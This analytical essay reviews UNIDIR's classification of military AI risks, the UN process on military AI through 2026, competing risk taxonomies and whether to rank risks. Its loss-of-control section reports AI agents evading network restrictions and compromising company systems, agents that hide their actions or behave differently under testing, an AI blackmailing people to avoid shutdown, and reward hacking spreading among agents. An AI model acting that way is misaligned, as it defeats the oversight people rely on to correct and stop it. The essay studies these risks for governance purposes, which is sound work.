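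The 2025 road map also departs from the 2024 scores. In it, Persi Paoli and his co-authors put a UN process first, although a new UN expert group had ranked last the year before. They argued that scattered talks on separate technologies leave gaps that malicious actors could exploit. In the 2024 workshop, however, some delegates worried about having too many forums, and Puscas thought small delegations might lack the staff for another one. A few respondents did give new international bodies high scores.

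### Whether UNIDIR influenced the UN

States' influence on UNIDIR is easier to document than UNIDIR's influence on states. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea organised regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe the participants as officials, lawyers and technical experts, some of them from armed forces. The 2025 paper relies on Afina's report on the consultations to explain how differently states understand the word "military". Resolution 79/239 had asked for views on opportunities as well as challenges, which is enough to explain the paper's section on opportunities, though that section might also be a response to the 2024 delegates.

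UNIDIR's best chance to influence governments came before they made their submissions to the Secretary-General. In March 2025 Persi Paoli and Afina published a briefing note to help them, with background on military AI, points to consider and suggested reading. Submissions were due on 11 April, so governments had less than six weeks to use the note. The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 summarised the states' submissions. It was the first such report on military AI, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The briefing note may have affected the report indirectly, but showing this would require comparing the note with the individual submissions.

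The paper by Persi Paoli and his five colleagues had a less direct route, because the summary covered only states. In May 2025 Afina and Persi Paoli wrote that UN calls for outside views do not make clear how much those views shape the final reports. They added that parts of the technical community never hear of the calls, and that organisations in the Global South often lack the capacity to respond. They argued more broadly that governance of military AI needs technical depth but must remain practical for the people who apply it. They thought most initiatives recognised this but gave no specifics.

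In the autumn of 2025, the Government of the Netherlands proposed a follow-up resolution and a three-day exchange of views in its statement *UNGA 1C80*, with the Secretary-General's report as the basis. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the resolution by a large majority on 6 November. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Russia and the United States opposed it. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

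The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA (2026) put the Secretary-General's report on the agenda of the opening session. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the United States did not attend. Many participants said that faster decisions and AI errors could cause escalation and kill civilians. Klare notes that US forces had already used AI, through the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

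Proposals in Geneva ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary information sharing. Russia rejected any binding measure, and participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador asked states to consider further steps for the General Assembly's autumn session, when the First Committee was due to receive a written summary of the discussions.

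The Geneva meeting looks like a small version of the UN forum that Persi Paoli and his co-authors had recommended a year earlier, but the evidence does not show that their recommendation led to it. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the process before the paper was written, and the Dutch named a different document as its basis. Both governments also help to fund his programme, so ideas may well pass in either direction between the governments and the programme. Delegates could also have worried about escalation and civilian deaths without a classification of risks.

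UNIDIR's plan also assumed that agreement on risks would make agreement on measures easier. A summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that only 35 of about 80 states signed its non-binding recommendations, which called on governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Some of the other states may have objected to different parts of the text.

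### The place of companies

Persi Paoli's 2020 paper called for a larger role for industry in arms control talks. The 2025 paper calls for companies, researchers and civil society to have a formal place in UN discussions of military AI. Companies could explain, for example, how they test whether a system is robust. The paper argues that this would make the resulting rules more realistic and more widely accepted.

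In November 2026 SIPRI warned of industry capture of military AI policy, in which companies with a commercial interest in the technology end up steering the rules for it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can ask a company how its software fails without letting it decide how much failure is acceptable. But the road map contains no rules on conflicts of interest, and it needs some. It also leaves open how far companies should be liable when military AI causes harm, a question in which they have an obvious stake. Companies can also afford to attend every meeting, unlike many of the organisations in the Global South that Afina and Persi Paoli were concerned about.

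### Priorities in June 2026

In a UNIDIR interview on 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva exchanges, Persi Paoli named four priorities: agentic AI, biosecurity, proliferation and a lexicon of AI security. Agentic AI, the subject of a UNIDIR report that November, is directly relevant to the fear of flash wars. The 2025 paper had given biosecurity little space, covering biological weapons in a short box with nuclear and chemical ones.

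The earlier work gives good reasons for the lexicon, even though it sounds like the most modest of the four. Participants in the 2024 workshop had raised the lack of agreed terms for AI, and a year later Persi Paoli's paper used "misuse" in two senses. States can still agree on measures without waiting for the lexicon. Workshop participants also heard that states had developed CBMs for outer space without a definition of a space weapon.

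## Disputes over what the classification covers and how it weighs risks

UNIDIR's six categories are one of several ways to classify AI risks. Puscas discussed two others when she wrote the 2023 classification. In 2020, RAND had sorted the risks of military AI from a US perspective into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks. In August 2023, two British institutes, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, sorted AI risks by when they occur in a system's life, from design and training to long-term use.

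Also in 2023, the AI company OpenAI and a research lab at Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the dangers covered in the workshop report were accidents, inadvertent escalation, unintentional conflict, the spread of weapons and interference with human diplomacy. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from earlier classifications, sorts risks more abstractly, by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it happens before or after release.

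Each scheme would file Puscas's stray border drone differently.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the drone would go |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | Kind of concern | Operational, then strategic if the two states clash |
| British institutes, 2023 | Stage of the system's life | Training and testing, if the training footage was too narrow |
| OpenAI–Berkeley workshop, 2023 | Effect of foundation models on states | Outside, unless a foundation model steers the drone |
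| MIT AI Risk Repository | Cause, intent and timing | Caused by AI, unintended, after release |
| UNIDIR, 2023 | Technology or global security | Safety, then miscalculation and perhaps escalation |

MIT's three questions would suit someone who wants to count incidents, which is hard to do with UNIDIR's overlapping categories. But they leave out the neighbouring state, which does not know whether anyone intended the flight. Confidence-building measures are supposed to reduce that uncertainty. The British scheme gives developers better guidance on when to act. Which scheme to choose depends mostly on who will use it, but some disagreements about UNIDIR's classification are more fundamental.

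### Loss of control

Loss of control is not one of the six categories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly established this panel of 40 experts in August 2025.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who now co-chairs the panel, told the Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he said scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions and never harm people. If he is right, a capable system could be dangerous even if nobody misuses it and no enemy tampers with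 it. He listed loss of human control separately from malicious use, and warned that AI could concentrate economic, political or military power.

Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer at the UN's disarmament office, made a contrary case in *AI risks for international peace and security*, an essay he wrote for ORF after the 2023 open letters on AI risk. He complained that public debate dwelt on "rogue AI" and hypothetical general intelligence, while people could already use ordinary civilian software to cause harm. He thought this was partly because private companies lead AI development and their definitions shape the discussion.

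At the Security Council, the US delegate also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'". He called the fixation on them a danger to progress and rejected centralised international control of AI, whereas Ovink wanted more work on AI risks, starting with the present ones.

Ovink later helped write a fuller account, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025). They class loss of control as a possible accident of AI that works too well. In one of their scenarios, a general-purpose system seizes critical infrastructure to blackmail people into leaving it switched on. They note that many in the field find such scenarios highly implausible, but that recent progress has led some prominent researchers to take them more seriously.

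UNIDIR has addressed loss of human control in several places. In 2023 Puscas put its technical side under specification problems and warned that deep learning, combined with brittleness, dramatically increased the risk of unexpected behaviour. She listed fast autonomous fighting under escalation, but it also involves a loss of human control, as do the flash wars in the 2025 paper.

UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, returned to this concern in October 2026, when he told journalists that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in warfare (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). Two weeks later, UNIDIR published *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), a report on what AI agents can do, how they might endanger peace and how to govern them. The report covered agents separately, which the 2023 classification had not done.

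Geiss is worried about people handing over decisions to machines or being unable to keep up with them, which can happen even when the machines do what their designers wanted. States can deal with this through rules on what to delegate, and UNIDIR's categories of escalation and human–machine interaction cover it well enough. Bengio, by contrast, is worried about a system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The 2023 scheme would put this under safety, where the usual remedy is more testing, but a system that can hide what it is doing may pass the tests.

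This is the best argument for a separate category, and events in 2026 strengthened it. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, with no person directing the individual steps. The panel first draws a fairly ordinary lesson, that basic cybersecurity had lapsed. It is more concerned that agents trained by today's methods may develop their own aims and hide what they do.

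The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it points out that failures can cross borders and that no single country or company sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This gives states a reason to share incident reports, as Persi Paoli and his co-authors had proposed, whatever category the incidents belong to.

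Agents may also behave differently in groups. SIPRI warned in 2025 that large numbers of interacting agents could be hard to predict and control. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested one version of this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

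Vaid's results are strong evidence that tests on single agents can miss what a group will do, but not that agents start or escalate wars. Cheating on a task also falls far short of escaping human control, because people may still be able to switch the agents off. The most likely military danger is within one side's own forces. If several surveillance agents learned from one another to inflate a count of enemy trucks, a commander might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

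States could account for agents without adding a category by asking how agents change each of the existing six. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, discuss how agents could affect strategic stability, proliferation and escalation, which are close to UNIDIR's headings. Keeping the six categories would work for faster cyberattacks or easier misuse, but less well for concealment, since a state cannot assess how an agent affects escalation if the agent behaves differently under assessment.

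An experiment could largely settle the question. Testers would approve a team of agents by the usual methods, put it into a simulated military operation, and then try to redirect or stop it. If approved agents obeyed in many varied trials, including some they could not recognise as tests, loss of control could stay classified under safety. If a fair number of them evaded the order, states would need measures that do not depend on the agents' good behaviour, and a separate category would be justified. Until then, a separate entry within the technology group seems worth having, because adding it takes little effort and the 2026 incident happened outside a laboratory.

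### Military and civilian AI

The 2023 classification covered civilian software, but by 2025 UNIDIR's programme was writing only about the military domain, in large part because the General Assembly had asked for views on military uses. UNIDIR also thought that states could not advance their discussions without clarifying what "the military domain" meant.

Another argument for the narrower scope is practical. A confidence-building measure is usually a commitment by a government about its own conduct. A government can order its army to test a system or announce an exercise, but it has much less control over a small software company, and none over a company abroad. Diplomats who tried to cover all of AI might also never finish negotiating.

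Boulanin and colleagues think a focus on military AI misses a large part of the danger. Drawing on a series of events between 2022 and 2025 and the views of more than 200 experts, they sort the risks of civilian AI by how the harm comes about. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology for harmful ends its makers would reject. Accidents happen without anyone intending harm. Structural risks come from AI's broader effects on economies and societies, such as job losses that lead to unrest.

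Their examples of misuse are the most concrete. The drone maker DJI opposes the use of its products as weapons, yet armed forces have flown them on a massive scale in Ukraine. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransoms and write the threats. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, a fake recording appeared in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He lost, but researchers still debate whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved.

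The drone case shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Once an army flies a commercial drone, UNIDIR's 2025 account covers it as part of the military domain. But the manufacturer decides much earlier whether the drone can track people by itself, and rules for armed forces do not apply to that decision. Boulanin and colleagues therefore direct much of their advice at developers. Smaller companies told them that harmful uses of their products were rarely a top priority.

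Diplomatic forums also leave a gap around how people could turn civilian AI into weapons. The UN talks on the Global Digital Compact largely excluded this question because military matters were outside their scope. The talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on responsible military AI have kept to military systems. A classification limited to the military domain fits the existing forums but makes this gap easier to overlook.

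The structural risks are a weaker reason to widen the scope. Unemployment may lead to unrest, and unrest to conflict, but the chain is long and many things besides AI affect each link. A classification that included every such chain would cover most of economic policy. SIPRI deals with this sensibly in its 2026 yearbook by covering military uses in one section and the risks of civilian AI in another.

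A shared record of serious incidents between states would provide better evidence than either side has now, provided it traced each incident back to the point where someone could have prevented it. Limiting the classification to military AI would be adequate if that was usually someone in an armed force, but UNIDIR would do better to return to its 2023 scope if it was often a developer or seller. The existing cases suggest that the classification should cover at least the deliberate misuse of civilian products.

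### Whether to rank the risks

Puscas chose not to prioritize the risks in 2023. She wrote that the states and others concerned would ultimately shape any confidence-building measures and might prioritize some risks later. This was reasonable for a UN institute, because member states disagree about what threatens them most. But the classification doesn't show a government with a small budget which risks to address first.

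The US standards institute defines risk as a combination of probability and harm, which suggests a way to rank risks. The simplest method is to multiply the two. Suppose, hypothetically, that a nuclear exchange would kill ten million people. If AI adds a one-in-10,000 chance of such an exchange each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but if the added chance is one in a million, the toll is ten. Targeting errors that kill 100 people a year would rank below the nuclear risk on the first estimate and above it on the second.

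Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-related nuclear war to within a factor of 100, so a single numerical ranking of risks would be mostly guesswork. Multiplying likelihood by severity also leaves out benefits. Puscas mentions the view of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that governments should weigh the risks of AI against the risks of not using it.

The evidence on escalation comes largely from reasoning about how crises work. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined how AI outside nuclear weapon systems could make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, so an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite in a conventional war could look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent.

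Chernavskikh and Palayer give no probabilities, but they show where the danger is greater. Russia and the United States can launch some nuclear weapons within minutes of a warning, which leaves little time to discover that software has misread a signal. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. AI that helps find and strike hidden missiles also threatens small arsenals more than large, varied ones. A state could use such comparisons to set priorities even without probabilities.

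They also cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. The models made the choices themselves, whereas an officer can reject a recommendation from decision-support software. The models are also old now. The experiment is a good reason not to let a language model decide alone, but it provides little evidence of how often a model's advice would change an officer's decision.

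There is some historical reason not to overstate the danger. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been relatively rare, because leaders under great tension have usually looked for a way out. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in 2025 that, in his country's recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. That conflict did not become nuclear, but a single case is weak evidence. AI could also weaken the human restraint that has kept accidental wars rare.

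Researchers can test proliferation risks more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than a scenario because participants had to do the physical work.

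The trial has clear limits. Its result was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a modest benefit, and novices may gain less from AI than people with some training. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. This is the company's judgement of its own model, and it does not measure how many people could make a weapon.

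The quality of the evidence for a risk is separate from the size of the danger, so proliferation should not be ranked below escalation because of one trial, or above it because researchers can test it more easily. UNIDIR could report both evidence quality and size of danger for each category, along with the conditions that make the danger worse. Delegates at its 2024 workshop had already scored measures by expected impact, and UNIDIR presented Puscas's report on that work as a realistic assessment of "current priorities". The project had therefore prioritized measures without explicitly comparing the risks behind them.

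Better experiments could make it possible to compare the risks of escalation and proliferation. For escalation, researchers could give officers the same simulated crisis, randomly assign some of them AI advice, and measure how often each group chose to attack. For proliferation, they could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and participants who have some scientific training. If repeated experiments found large effects in one area and none in the other, that would justify moving money and diplomatic time to the first. States would still have to combine the results with intelligence and historical judgement, because the experiments would not show how often real crises occur or how many people want to build such weapons.
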